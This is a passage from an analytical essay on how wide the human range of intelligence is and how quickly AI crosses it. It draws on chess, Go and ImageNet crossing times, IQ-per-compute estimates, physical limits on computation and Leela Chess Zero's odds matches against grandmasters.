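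AI Impacts accepts that human brains are nearly identical in design, but not that AI would therefore cross the human range almost at once. Katja Grace, who wrote its main reply, compares people to a yard full of rocket cars that look alike, though some go at hundreds of miles an hour and others barely crawl. A rocket car with a broken fuel tank may need only an afternoon's repair, because its design is nearly complete. A homemade car that crawls at the same speed may need two centuries of engineering. In the same way, an AI that performs like a badly impaired person may be nowhere near performing like a healthy one. Grace's most extreme example is a dead person's brain, which closely resembles a living one. AI passed the level of dead people years ago, but nobody took this as a sign that it would soon surpass living people.

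Harmful mutations could continually impair human brains in small ways. Suppose each child has one new harmful mutation on average, and each such mutation reduces its carrier's number of descendants by 1%. Natural selection then takes about a hundred generations to remove a typical mutation, so the average person carries about a hundred of them. The number varies by chance, with most people carrying between 80 and 120. If these mutations also impair thinking, people will differ in ability, however hard it would be to improve the brain's design.

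The numbers are invented, but the argument works for any similar ones and weakens both sides. Similar brains don't show that an AI would cross the human range quickly, because it's easier to break a good machine than to build one. Large differences in performance don't show that human intelligence is hard to improve either, since we should expect some differences anyway. The strength of the argument depends on how much of the variation comes from harmful mutations. If geniuses owed their ability to a recent improvement in the brain's architecture, their existence would suggest that such improvements are fairly easy to find.

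### Small ratios and large results

In 1935 the American psychologist David Wechsler, who later designed the best-known IQ tests, tried to measure the human range directly. He collected about ninety sets of measurements and, for each, calculated the ratio of the second-highest person in a thousand to the second-lowest. Stephenson (1936), in a review also titled *The Range of Human Capacities*, listed ratios of 1.86 for pulse rate, 2.02 for the high jump, 2.50 for sorting cards and 3.81 for a hard learning test. Wechsler concluded that people differ much less than they usually think.

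These ratios need a scale with a true zero, which some of Wechsler's measures lack. He gave 1.04 for body temperature, but a range that comes to 1.04 in degrees Celsius is only about 1.005 in kelvin. His ratio of 2.30 for IQ has the same problem. Counts of correct answers do have a zero, but where that zero falls depends on the test. Stephenson described a university entrance test on which the corresponding scores were 50 and 400, a ratio of eight. He thought more questions and more time would widen the gap. Adding 100 questions that everybody could answer would instead lower the ratio to 3.3, with scores of 150 and 500.

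Training can also matter more than the differences Wechsler measured. He used "capacity" to mean what a person can do now, not what they could do with training, as Genetics and Human Agency's *David Wechsler on cognitive capacity* points out. In an experiment that Anders Ericsson and colleagues published in 1980, a student who could at first repeat about seven digits from memory could repeat 79 after more than 230 hours of practice, an elevenfold increase.

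Still, Wechsler's small ratios seem broadly right for simple tasks measured in natural units, such as seconds or centimetres. Achievements differ far more. In *On the Statistics of Individual Variations of Productivity in Research Laboratories* (1957), the physicist William Shockley found that some scientists published at least fifty times as fast as others. He noted that people differ much less in how fast they run a mile or speak.

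His explanation was that the abilities needed to publish multiply together. A researcher has to find a good problem, make progress on it, recognise a worthwhile result, write it up and so on, and someone who is very bad at any of these will publish very little. *The fair reward problem* (2019) gives an example with ten sub-tasks, in which a person who is 50% better at each one produces 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, times as much.

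This example assumes that the same person is better at everything, and the result depends heavily on that assumption. Suppose a job requires eight abilities, and on each one the top person in a thousand has 2.5 times as much as the bottom person. If the same people came top in all eight, the best would produce about 1,500 times as much as the worst. If the abilities were unrelated, hardly anyone would be near the top or bottom in all of them, and the ratio would be only about 13. A correlation of just under 0.2 between each pair of abilities would give a ratio of fifty, about what Shockley found. The ratios of 13 and fifty assume that the logarithm of each ability follows a bell curve.

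So Wechsler and Shockley can both be right. People may be close together on each component of a task but far apart in results, which makes the curve relating ability to results steep. Recent data fit this fairly well. *Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science* (2025) estimates researchers' productivity, not just their output, and finds that it differs by roughly a factor of ten. In manufacturing, the usual gap between more and less productive firms is a factor of 1.5 to 5.

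But other factors multiply along with ability. *Causal asymmetry suggests productivity underlies scientific collaboration* (2026) finds that the logarithm of researchers' output follows a bell curve, as expected if many factors multiply. Those factors may include cumulative advantage, in which early success attracts money and attention that make later success easier. Two equally able scientists could publish very different amounts because one had a lucky first year. A large gap in publications is therefore weak evidence of a large gap in ability, and a gap in prizes is even weaker evidence.

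Another common argument for a wide range is circular. An ordinary person is indeed no closer than a chimpanzee to inventing general relativity or solving a famous open problem in mathematics, but these tasks are famous for being at the very top of human ability. If the range were a hundred times narrower, there would still be tasks that only the best people could do. Very few high jumpers have cleared 2.40 metres. If we counted only jumps over that height, those few would be infinitely better than everyone else, including people who have jumped 2.35.

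Defenders of the argument can instead use the example of mathematical research in general, which nobody defines by its most famous problems. Most adults still contribute nothing to it. That suggests a threshold within the human range, but people just above and just below it may be very close in ability.

### How long did machines take to cross it?

AI Impacts also measured the human range by how long AI took to cross it. Its first analysis found that chess programs took about forty years to go from an Elo rating of 1300 (a weak club player) to 2800 (about world-champion level). This figure relied partly on a forecast from around 1993, which turned out to be roughly right. The analysis also found that Go programs took about 25 years to cover most of the human range. AI Impacts later dated these and other crossings more carefully.

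| Task | Start of crossing | End of crossing | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner level, 1957 | Rated above every human, 2006 | About 49 |
| English draughts | Beginner level, about 1956 | Near the best human, 1994 | About 38 |
| Go | Better than beginners by 1987 | Top human level, 2017 | Over 30 |
| StarCraft | Beginner level, 1998 | Strong professional, 2018 | About 21 |
| Detecting eye disease in diabetics | Just below specialists, 1996 | Level with specialists, 2016 | 20 |
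| Recognising photographs (ImageNet) | Untrained human, 2012 | Trained human, 2015 | 3 |

The early dates are rough. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (AI Impacts, 2020) takes its starting point from a book that gives no source for it. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) relies partly on informed guesses, because early programs didn't play in rated tournaments. *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (AI Impacts) bases its claim that a 1956 program could beat beginners partly on a report that IBM's share price rose when the company showed the program to shareholders. *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (Korzekwa, 2020) relies on private conversations with programmers for the beginner level. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy* (Johnson) gives a crossing time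 of about ten years, but the dates it lists are twenty years apart.

Even so, programs took at least two decades to cross the human range in every game. The first complete chess program apparently played at beginner level, so chess programs spent almost no time below the human range and about half a century inside it. If the crowded line is right, programs should spend most of their time below the level of the village idiot.

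But a crossing time depends on both the width of the range and the speed of progress, so fifty years could mean a wide range or slow progress. It is also unclear when progress towards beginner-level chess began, since making a computer that could play at all took centuries of mathematics and engineering.

Grace (2015), in *The slow traversal of 'human-level'*, also acknowledged that board games might be exceptions. She thought machine translation and driving were progressing gradually too, and that the clearest cases of AI crossing the human range quickly were in easy or narrow tasks such as arithmetic. If an AI's general ability is a collection of narrow skills that each take decades to cross the human range, it should also take decades. A method that improved many skills at once could be quicker, but Grace saw no particular reason to expect that it would be.

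### Why was it so slow?

Alexander had used Go as an example of a sudden leap past humans. After reading Grace's figures, he considered several explanations on Slate Star Codex and wasn't satisfied with any of them.

He first objected that harmful mutations explain why people differ, but not why those differences should look large beside the gap between a mouse and a person. The objection is fair, though Grace had only set out to show that similar brains don't guarantee that AI will cross the human range quickly.

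Another possibility is that chess makes poor use of the brain. Alexander imagines a girl whose parents have locked her expensive gaming computer so that it runs only Minecraft, a game about building with blocks. She needs a calculator, so she builds one out of blocks, but it manages only a couple of operations per second, however powerful the computer is. A weak chess player may be in the same position, with a powerful brain running a very poor imitation of a chess machine. The worst human players would then be close to the worst possible players, and the range from them to a champion would be very wide.

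This theory predicts narrow ranges and quick crossings for tasks that brains evolved to do. Alexander rejected it because self-driving cars seemed in 2017 to have stalled between the worst and the best human drivers, even though driving depends on seeing objects and coordinating movement, which brains do well. Driving is a weak counterexample, because drivers differ in sobriety and patience as well as ability, and his description of the worst drivers included drunk ones. Image recognition fits the theory better. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020), programs took at least 14 years to match an untrained person and only three more to pass a trained one.

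Alexander next suggested that machines are far above humans at some parts of a task and far below at others, so their average falls within the human range. But he was surprised that the average would fall there so often. A reader gave a good explanation, that people hold contests between humans and computers only where both have a chance. Nobody holds contests in compiling spreadsheets, which the computer would win, or in political charm, which it would lose.

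Uneven skills would also make AI look slow to cross the human range. Suppose a job has ten parts, and AI takes one year to go from the worst human level to the best on each. If it starts on a new part every three years, its average skill across the ten parts takes 28 years to cross the human range, even though the range is narrow on every part.

The boldest explanation is that humans differ widely in intelligence. Alexander imagines a scale on which a mouse scores 10, a chimpanzee 20, the village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. An AI that took five years to reach the chimpanzee's score and kept up the same pace would need another 45 years to reach Einstein's. Most of its progress would happen inside the human range, as AI's progress in chess did.

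Alexander cites a sample of 46 men whose brains ranged from 1,050 to 1,500 cubic centimetres. Chimpanzee brains range from 275 to 500, so the spread among the men is nearly as large as the gap between the smallest-brained man and the largest-brained chimpanzee. This is poor evidence about intelligence. Grace gives a correlation of roughly a third between brain size and intelligence in humans, and the smallest-brained man was presumably much closer in intelligence to the other men than to a chimpanzee. Alexander admits that brain size is a very weak proxy, but he suspects that it understates the differences between people, because a mutation can make a brain less efficient without making it smaller.

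Progress in chess may also have been slow because of how the programs worked. As another reader pointed out, the old programs searched through possible moves and replies, and each extra move they looked ahead multiplied the work, so looking further ahead required exponentially faster computers. Grace estimates that each doubling of computing power added 30 to 60 Elo points. At that rate, going from 1300 to 2800 takes 25 to 50 doublings.

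She also makes a very rough guess that doubling the size of a human brain would add about 300 points, so only five doublings would cover the same range. The guess extends a weak correlation among ordinary brains to a brain twice the normal size, and she calls the steps behind it problematic. But if she is even roughly right, an AI that gained ability as brains do could cross the range much faster than the old chess programs did. Their slow progress is therefore evidence of how ability rose with one input, not necessarily of how far apart players are.

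### Yudkowsky changes his mind about the time

Language models provided a test outside games. In 2025, when someone on X wrote that the chart with a tiny gap between the village idiot and Einstein had been completely wrong, Yudkowsky agreed that he had underestimated the distance, partly out of youthful idealism. But he added that AI had crossed the gap in about five years, less than 7% of its 75-year history, and had arguably reached the village idiot's level only with GPT-4o or o1, two OpenAI models from 2024. He also said he had won a bet on the subject, apparently about when AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

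Yudkowsky's concession confused some readers, who thought *My Childhood Role Model* was about how much room there is above Einstein. Slow progress up to Einstein's level does not refute that. Yudkowsky replied that he had been wrong about how long AI would take to go from seeming like a village idiot to seeming like Einstein, but was conceding nothing about the room above Einstein.

His earlier writing supports his account of what he meant. The essay begins with his lectures on the intelligence explosion, the idea that AI could improve itself very rapidly. His 2006 draft chapter describes an AI that slowly passes mice and chimpanzees, then crosses the tiny gap between a village idiot and Einstein in about a month. He said he didn't find this exact scenario plausible, mainly because he didn't expect the early progress to be so steady. But he clearly thought the drawing had something to do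 with time, and so did many of the people who copied it.

Other defenders of the crowded line reply that language models are an unfair test, because they learn from human writing. A model that learns to predict text from the internet quickly acquires the abilities of the people who wrote most of it. Going further is harder, since there is much less text by brilliant people and none by superhuman minds. So progress might slow around the human level even if the human range is tiny.

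This objection is reasonable, but it predicts a slowdown. Critics point out that progress on measures such as METR's time horizon has been at least as fast since models reached a roughly human standard. Supporters answer that developers had to find new methods to sustain that progress, whereas the earlier gains came from running one method on more data.

A related objection is that the models make up for mediocre reasoning with enormous knowledge. They were trained on far more text than any person has read, but they need many more examples than a person does to learn something new. Game-playing programs also improve much less than a person does from a thousand games. On this view, the models haven't crossed the human range of intelligence, because they were never at the village idiot's level. That may be right, but it makes the original prediction very hard to test. If we start timing only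 when a machine matches an ordinary person at everything, including learning, it may already be far ahead of Einstein at most things, and the crossing will look quick because we started timing so late.

### Fast crossings and the choice of test

On some tests, AI has recently passed the human average very quickly. ARC-AGI-2 is a set of puzzles in which the solver sees a few examples of coloured grids changing according to a hidden rule, then applies the rule to a new grid. Human test-takers averaged 60%. The best AI score verified by the test's organisers rose from 3% in May 2025 to 84.6% in February 2026.

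This doesn't show that AI crossed the human range in nine months, because the 60% is an average and we would also need to know what weak and strong solvers score. The designers kept only puzzles that at least two people had solved, so a good enough solver could in principle get them all right. They also chose puzzles that people find fairly easy and the AI systems of the time found very hard. AI scores on such a test start near zero, which leaves them a lot of room to rise if AI improves.

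Percentages can exaggerate the speed as well. Suppose AI ability rises by one unit a year on a scale like Epoch's. If a benchmark's slope is 1, the score takes four years to go from 12% to 88%. If the slope is 4, perhaps because all the questions are about equally hard, the same rise takes one year, even though the AI is improving at the same rate. A steeper slope also spreads out the scores of human test-takers, so the time AI takes to get from the weakest person's score to the strongest person's doesn't change. But when a chart shows only the average human score, readers can't compare the AI's rise with the range of human scores.

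Even when both ends of the human range are defined, its measured width depends on who took the test. In chess, the top is the best of many millions of players, some of whom have trained since childhood. For ImageNet, the top was the better of two people who had practised on a few hundred pictures, and the bottom was the median score of five people at or around AI Impacts. If millions of people had competed at labelling photographs for a century, the best of them would probably have made fewer mistakes, and AI would have needed more than three years to catch up.

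For some tasks, there is no record of when AI reached the lower end of the human range. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* began as an attempt to time more of these crossings, but changed direction partly because researchers had tested some programs only against experts. Those tests cover only the last part of the crossing, so they make AI's progress look faster than it was.

How long Go programs took to cross the human range depends greatly on the starting point. In 1997 the best program won a prize for beating an eleven-year-old who gave it a head start of eleven stones. Nearly twenty years later, in March 2016, AlphaGo defeated Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. The crossing took only six months if it is counted from September 2015, when no program had yet beaten a professional in an even game.

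## How steep is the curve above the human range?

AlphaGo reached the top of the human range at Go. The input curve determines how much further a machine can get, and the payoff curve determines what it would gain by going further. People who doubt that superhuman minds will matter much tend to point to the growing input needed for each improvement, while people who fear such minds point to what they could do, so each group may be right about the curve it has in mind.

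### Fifty IQ points for ten times the computation

The LessWrong post that called an IQ of 3000 implausible puts a number on the input curve. It measures the input in *effective compute*, the computation used in training, adjusted for improvements in the methods that use it. The argument, from 2026, goes like this:

1. AI models typically go from scoring below 10% on a new benchmark to scoring above 90% in six months to two years, or about a year on average.
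2. Effective compute has been growing roughly tenfold a year, so this rise takes about one order of magnitude (a factor of ten) of effective compute.
3. On IQ tests that use item response theory, a person's chance of getting a typical question right also goes from 10% to 90%, over about 50 IQ points.
4. If both rises represent the same gain in ability, each order of magnitude of effective compute is worth about 50 IQ points.

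Going from an IQ of 100 to 1000 would then take 18 orders of magnitude more effective compute, or a billion billion times as much. It would also take about nine orders of magnitude more training data, because a larger model needs more data. The author calls the figure of 50 IQ points per order of magnitude a rough guess and allows anything from 25 to 100, so the increase in compute could be between 9 and 36 orders of magnitude.

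The comparison between benchmarks and IQ questions is the weakest part of this estimate. A benchmark contains easy and hard questions, so its score rises more gradually with ability than the chance of answering any one question correctly. If a whole benchmark spans more ability than a single IQ question, an order of magnitude is worth more than 50 points.

Direct tests give a lower figure. A project called TrackingAI gave IQ tests to AI models, and the best scores rose from about 90 in early 2024 to about 125 by mid-2026, or 15 to 20 points a year. At that rate, an IQ of 1000 is around fifty orders of magnitude away. The author treats this rate as a lower bound, because uneven abilities make progress on a whole test look slower than it is. That correction is reasonable, but nobody knows how large it should be.

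It is also unclear what an IQ of 1000 would mean, since IQ is based on ranking people. Only about one person in 76 billion would score 200 or more, and that is roughly nine times the number of people now alive, so there is nobody to rank above that score. In another online discussion, a defender of the logarithmic view conceded that the analogy with IQ was unjustified, given how IQ scales are built, but still thought a logarithmic scale described ordinary human scores passably well.

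One reader of the post objected that the benchmark curves get their shape from how people design tests. Nobody releases a benchmark that current models already pass, and designers choose questions hard enough to last a while. Scores on any fixed test must also level off near 100%. The reader expected the curves to look much the same however fast AI was improving.

The author replied that a logarithmic scale gives the simplest description. The curves are symmetrical and about equally wide on that scale, while on an ordinary scale they would be lopsided and would get wider as computation grew. But the curves would look the same against the logarithm of anything that had grown tenfold a year, whether or not it caused the improvement. If each benchmark lasts about a year, the curves will be about equally wide when plotted against the date, and the logarithm of any exponentially growing quantity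 rises steadily with the date.

Another reader doubted the formula because small models, which developers often train to imitate large ones, didn't seem 30 to 100 IQ points less intelligent. The author would expect a gap of about 30 points between two models if one is twice the size of the other. On TrackingAI's tests, Claude Opus 5 scored 130 and the cheaper Claude Sonnet 5 scored 113, a gap of 17. The author suggests that learning by imitation is unusually efficient, but notes that the price difference between these two models fits the lower rate of 15 to 20 points per order of magnitude fairly well.

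The formula doesn't obviously fit people. Nearly everyone's IQ falls within a range of 90 points, which the formula equates to a 60-fold difference in effective compute, but human brains differ far less than that in size and energy use. *Scaling laws vs individual differences* notes that in machine learning, equal reductions in error require multiplying the size of the model or its data by a constant factor, yet people with similar brains differ noticeably in ability. It suggests that some brains may be more efficient, or may devote more of their neurons to deliberate thought. If so, a small change in design can improve ability as much as a large increase in computation.

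Language models provide better evidence that further gains get harder, without relying on IQ. A model's loss is its average error in predicting text. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* defines accuracy as one divided by the loss, and reports that accuracy grows as the 1/20th power of the computation used to train the model. Ten times as much computation therefore raises accuracy by about 12%, and doubling accuracy takes about a million (2²⁰) times as much.

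Each factor of ten multiplies accuracy by 1.12 instead of adding a fixed amount, so the curve isn't strictly logarithmic, but it is still very flat. However, accuracy at predicting text is only loosely related to intelligence. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares this accuracy to human reaction time, which is weakly correlated with intelligence, though nobody thinks that someone who reacts twice as fast is twice as smart.

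### How far away are the physical limits?

Brains run into physical limits sooner than computers do. According to Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence*, the human brain makes up 2% of the body's weight but uses 20% of the body's energy at rest, and the cortex uses most of its energy for communication. Signals have further to travel in a larger brain. Thicker axons, the fibres that carry signals between neurons, are faster, but doubling an axon's width doubles its energy use and speeds up its signals by only about 40%. Wiring also takes up a larger share of the volume of larger brains.

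Smaller neurons would shorten the distances, but they are noisier. A neuron fires when protein gates in its surface open, and random heat can also open them. A thick axon has so many gates that one stray opening makes no difference. Simon Laughlin, a neuroscientist at Cambridge, and his colleagues calculated that in an axon 150 to 200 nanometres wide, one stray opening can set off a false signal. The thinnest axons in the brain probably produce about six false signals a second, and slightly thinner ones would produce more than a hundred.

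Laughlin doubts there is a hard limit on what brains can do, and expects diminishing returns instead. His calculation applies to brains made of neurons. According to the same article, written when the latest transistors measured 22 nanometres, transistors would become unpredictable at about 10 nanometres, where a single stray atom could change how one behaves. Engineers have kept improving chips since then, partly by redesigning the transistor, whereas evolution is limited to modifying existing parts.

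Computers have limits of their own. Erasing one bit of information releases at least this much heat:

minimum heat = kT ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature, the minimum is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The LessWrong post estimates that chips will reach this limit after about five more orders of magnitude of improvement. Computers that avoid erasing information could in principle use less energy than this, but nobody has built one that competes with ordinary chips.

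The post also allows about five orders of magnitude for better algorithms. That leaves eight of the eighteen to come from building and powering more computers. By the post's figures, data centres use about 1% of all electricity, so expanding them by just two orders of magnitude would take as much electricity as the world now generates.

A computer that captured the sun's entire output might provide 25 orders of magnitude more computation than today's AI chips. The author estimates that this would add 1,000 to 1,500 IQ points and concludes that an IQ of around 2000 is physically impossible in our solar system. This conclusion depends heavily on how many points each order of magnitude adds. At 100 points per order, which the author also considers possible, 25 orders from hardware and five from algorithms would add 3,000 points. Either way, these limits hardly constrain a mind 100 points beyond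 the best humans, which the author estimates would take only two more orders of magnitude.

### What did evolution pay for human intelligence?

Yudkowsky argued in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) against the view that intelligence gets steeply harder to increase. He asked how much ability a mind gains from more brain, more computation or better design, which he called the returns on cognitive investment. The question matters most for an AI that can improve itself, a process he compared to a nuclear chain reaction. If each improvement leads to 0.9 further improvements on average, a first improvement produces ten in total and then the process dies out. If each leads to 1.1, the process keeps growing until something else stops it.

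Yudkowsky's main evidence is the evolution of our ancestors. As they became more intelligent, natural selection still worked by sorting random mutations, at a rate he assumes was roughly constant. If each gain in intelligence had needed ten times as much selection as the last, progress would soon have slowed drastically. Instead, brains kept growing over a few million years, which suggests that additional neurons still brought a net benefit. Better designs may even have made each additional neuron more useful.

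Language models have improved fairly steadily, but only because developers increased the inputs exponentially. On Yudkowsky's reading, our ancestors also improved steadily, but their input grew by only one generation at a time. If he is right, the logarithmic relationship between inputs and capability may be a feature of current methods rather than of intelligence itself.

There are several good replies. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued in *Takeoff speeds* (2018) that evolution had hardly selected chimpanzees for the abilities that make humans so powerful, such as using technology and building up culture. Once these abilities began to matter for survival, easy gains were available. AI developers have been trying to make their systems useful all along, so he doesn't expect them to find similarly neglected improvements.

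Selection pressure may not have been constant either. If our ancestors had to outwit each other, each gain in intelligence would have made the next one more valuable, so selection for intelligence would have grown stronger. The economist Robin Hanson, who has debated Yudkowsky on this subject since 2008, attributes human success mainly to culture, so he considers that success poor evidence of what better brains can do.

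The evolutionary growth of brains also doesn't show that returns to extra neurons were constant or rising. For brains to keep growing, the benefit of each additional neuron only had to outweigh the burden of extra food and more difficult births. A neuron could have met that condition with half as much benefit as the one before. The evolutionary record is a good reason to doubt that every step must take ten times the resources of the last, but it covers only the range below modern humans.

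### Small errors in long tasks

Small gains in ability may be worth a great deal even if they become very expensive. *Intelligence = log(Compute)*, a blog post by just a tourist about spending on AI, recounts a February 2025 essay in which Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. In the same essay, he claimed that the value of steadily increasing intelligence grows faster than exponentially. Altman benefits if investors believe this, but there is at least one simple way that small gains in ability can have large effects.

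Suppose a task consists of many steps, each step succeeds with probability p, and a single failure ruins the task. The chance of completing n steps is pⁿ, so the length of task that succeeds half the time is:

n = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

| Reliability per step | Steps in a task that succeeds half the time |
|---|---|
| 90% | about 7 |
| 99% | about 69 |
| 99.9% | about 693 |
| 99.99% | about 6,931 |

Improving from 90% to 99% adds nine percentage points and 62 steps. Improving from 99.9% to 99.99% adds more than 6,000 steps but less than a tenth of a percentage point, so progress would seem to have almost stopped on a test of single steps.

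Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested how long language models can keep going on a very easy task. They gave each model a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. On every turn they named a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge, so any failure came from carrying out the steps.

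The researchers tested seven models from two families, Qwen3 and Gemma3. All but the smallest in each family got the first step right almost every time. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error. Larger models kept going much longer than smaller ones, and the improvement showed no sign of slowing as size increased, although three or four sizes per family are too few to establish a trend.

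A model that was right 99% of the time on every turn would have lasted 69 turns, so these models must have become less accurate as they went on. To find out why, Sinha and his colleagues rewrote the models' earlier answers to include a chosen share of mistakes. The more mistakes a model's record contained, the more it made at turn 100. Very large models had the same problem, but reasoning models did not.

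The researchers also measured how many numbers leading models could add in a single turn while getting the right total at least 80% of the time. GPT-5 could add 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. By the formula, these lengths correspond to reliabilities of about 99.99%, 99.95% and 99.81% per step. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro therefore differ by less than 0.2 percentage points per step but 18-fold in length.

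These models date from 2025 and have since been replaced, but the arithmetic applies to any model. The formula's assumptions matter more than the models' age. It treats every mistake as fatal, but people often notice and fix their mistakes. A worker who makes a mistake in 1% of steps but catches nine out of ten of them will do about as well as one who is 99.9% reliable. Real projects also usually contain a few steps that are much harder than the rest, and someone who can't do one of those won't finish, however reliable they are at the others. A pocket calculator could add up thousands of numbers without a mistake, so getting many steps right in a row isn't enough to show intelligence.

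On some tasks, the early gains in success rate matter most. The essay questioning the axes of AI charts contrasts flying an aircraft, where anything short of near-perfect control is useless, with scientific discovery, where even a low success rate could be transformative. A researcher with a 5% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 50 independent attempts. With a 1% chance per attempt, the chance is still 39%. So going from 0% to 1% may be worth more than going from 50% to 100%, as long as someone can recognise a correct solution and the attempts don't all fail for the same reason.

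Under the logarithmic argument, the first minds able to solve problems at a new level of difficulty should find many valuable ones still unsolved. Later gains at that level may be smaller because the easiest of those problems will be gone. Solving one problem can also make others easier, so it is hard to predict the value of the next step in ability from the value of the last.

### Chess beyond the best humans

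In chess, we can directly measure how much superhuman skill helps. Computer rating lists put the strongest engines at about 3,600, some 750 points above Carlsen's 2,850. With that gap, an engine would be expected to score about 75 times as much as Carlsen. The comparison is loose, because engines earn these ratings by playing each other.

At this level, further skill wins surprisingly few ordinary games. Hindustan Times' *Black is OK. White has a problem*, a column on modern opening play, notes that the vast majority of games between engines end in draws, as do most correspondence games where players may consult engines. Engines have found adequate defences in openings that experts used to consider unplayable for Black. Perfect play probably leads to a draw, though nobody has proved it.

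Tournament organisers now make engines start from positions in which one side already has an advantage, so that it's easier to tell the engines apart. Suppose the better of two engines wins 2% of ordinary games and draws the rest. Its score of 51% gives it a rating lead of 7 points. From unbalanced positions, the same engine might win when it has the advantage and draw when it doesn't, for a score of 75% and a lead of 191 points. The lead grows even though neither engine has changed, because unbalanced positions give the better one more chances to show its skill.

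Games played *at odds*, in which the engine starts without one of its pieces, do the same for the gap between engines and people. The engine Leela Chess Zero has played many such games against humans. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) reports two early matches in which the engine played without a knight. David Navara, a grandmaster (the highest title in chess), beat it comfortably in March 2024. Nine months later, the engine beat Awonder Liang, whose rating was almost identical to Navara's.

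In between, the developers had given the engine a neural network trained for odds games. Leela Chess Zero's *Fine tuning Lc0 network for odds games* (2024) describes an unofficial match in which the specialised network beat another grandmaster, Aleksandr Lenderman, by 14 wins to 2. The older version was already far better than any human at ordinary chess, but that wasn't enough to make up for a missing knight. The engine also had to get good at recovering from losing positions against an opponent who makes mistakes.

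Humans did better when they had more time. In January 2025, Joel Benjamin, a former US champion, played eight games against the engine, which started each game without one of its knights. He had an hour per game plus 30 seconds a move, while the engine took only a second or two per move. *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (Blass, 2025) quotes Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who helps run the odds programs, as saying that Benjamin won two games, lost one and drew five. Later that week, Fabiano Caruana, then ranked second in the world, lost 8.5–0.5 to the same handicapped engine at blitz, in which each player has only a few minutes.

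A missing rook is an even larger handicap. Kaufman reports in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* that Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best blitz players, lost a match at rook odds by 9.5 to 4.5. In the most careful test at a slow pace, held in November 2025, players at a Jerusalem chess club competed for prize money under supervision.

| Opponent | Engine plays without | Human's time | Engine's wins, draws, losses |
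|---|---|---|---|
| Navara | Knight | Mostly a few minutes | 2, 2, 6 |
| Lenderman | Knight | 15 minutes, plus 10 seconds a move | 14, 2, 2 |
| Liang | Knight | Mostly a few minutes | 6, 7, 1 |
| Benjamin | Knight | 60 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | 1, 5, 2 |
| Nakamura | Rook | 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | 7, 5, 2 |
| Jerusalem players | Rook | 90 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | 18, 8, 5 |

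The Jerusalem players were strong amateurs and masters, with an average rating of 2166. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025), the engine performed like a player rated 2321 against them, even though it was playing up to a dozen games at once at blitz speed. Every player who beat it at rook odds had an accuracy score of at least 97%, as judged by another engine. In blitz games at the same odds against grandmasters from the world's top fifty, it performed at 2909. Longer thinking time therefore seems to be worth about 600 rating points to human opponents.

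Kaufman estimates that in slow games, an engine without a rook evenly matches a player rated about 2400, and an engine without a knight evenly matches one rated about 2600. If the full-strength engine is rated around 3600, playing without a rook lowers its rating by roughly 1200 points, and playing without a knight by roughly 1000. These figures are very rough, partly because many of the Jerusalem players were teenagers whose ratings may have lagged behind their skill.

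The engine has since done well with even larger handicaps. In early 2026, Kaufman offered $300 to the first titled player to win a 30-game blitz series in which the engine started each game without its queen and the human started without a knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that several grandmasters tried, but only Jeffery Xiong, one of the strongest blitz players in the world, won. Beating the engine took more than 70 moves on average, because it kept blocking the position and setting new problems, and each extra move gave the human another chance to make a mistake.

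In chess, skill can make up for a surprising amount of missing material, but only if the opponent makes mistakes. A perfect player who started with an extra rook would presumably never lose. Skill also can't win without some minimum of material, because a lone king can't give checkmate. Extra thinking time helped the humans because it reduced their mistakes, so the value of the engine's skill also depended on its opponents and the conditions.

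### Ceilings, luck and narrow margins

On some tasks, further ability eventually stops helping, except perhaps with speed. A child who has learned never to lose at noughts and crosses plays it as well as any possible mind. Giving the right change also has a ceiling, and ordinary chess seems to have one not far above today's engines.

Other tasks are limited by luck or missing information. No amount of intelligence helps anyone predict a fair roulette wheel from its past results. Weather forecasting is a less extreme case. If small errors in a forecast doubled every two days, measuring today's weather ten times as precisely would extend the useful forecast by less than a week. A better forecaster can make fuller use of the measurements but can't recover details that nobody recorded.

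Contests work differently, because the result depends on being better than the opponent, and small advantages can add up over many rounds. A side with a 52% chance of winning each round has about a 66% chance of winning a majority of 101 rounds, and about a 90% chance over 1,001. This is partly why the better player wins more reliably at tennis than the better team does at football, where a single goal may decide the match. If the winner also takes the whole prize, as with a patent or a contract, a tiny difference in ability can decide who gets it.

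The curve relating ability to results therefore differs from task to task, both within the human range and above it. The same extra ability could be worthless for noughts and crosses, slightly useful for weather forecasting and decisive in a patent race.

### When costs and payoffs both rise

Results can grow faster than computation even when ability grows only logarithmically with computation, as they did for the four invented minds A to D. If each tenfold increase in computation adds one unit of ability, results keep up with computation only if each added unit multiplies them by at least ten. Bigger minds produce steadily less relative to the computation they use if each unit only triples the results, and steadily more if each unit multiplies them by 30. We therefore can't tell from the logarithm alone whether further progress is worth the computation.

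The length of tasks that AI can complete gives a rough idea of where current systems stand. Sinha and colleagues quote a finding that METR's time horizons were doubling every seven months, while Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) put the doubling time at roughly four months. At these rates, horizons grow about three- to eightfold in a year. If effective compute grows tenfold in the same year, task length grows less than proportionally to compute.

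But much of the growth in effective compute comes from better methods, which don't require more chips. Epoch AI has estimated that the actual computation used to train leading models grows about four- or fivefold a year. On the faster estimate of time horizons, task length is growing faster than that computation. An eight-hour task may or may not be worth eight times as much as a one-hour task, and the ratio surely varies between jobs.

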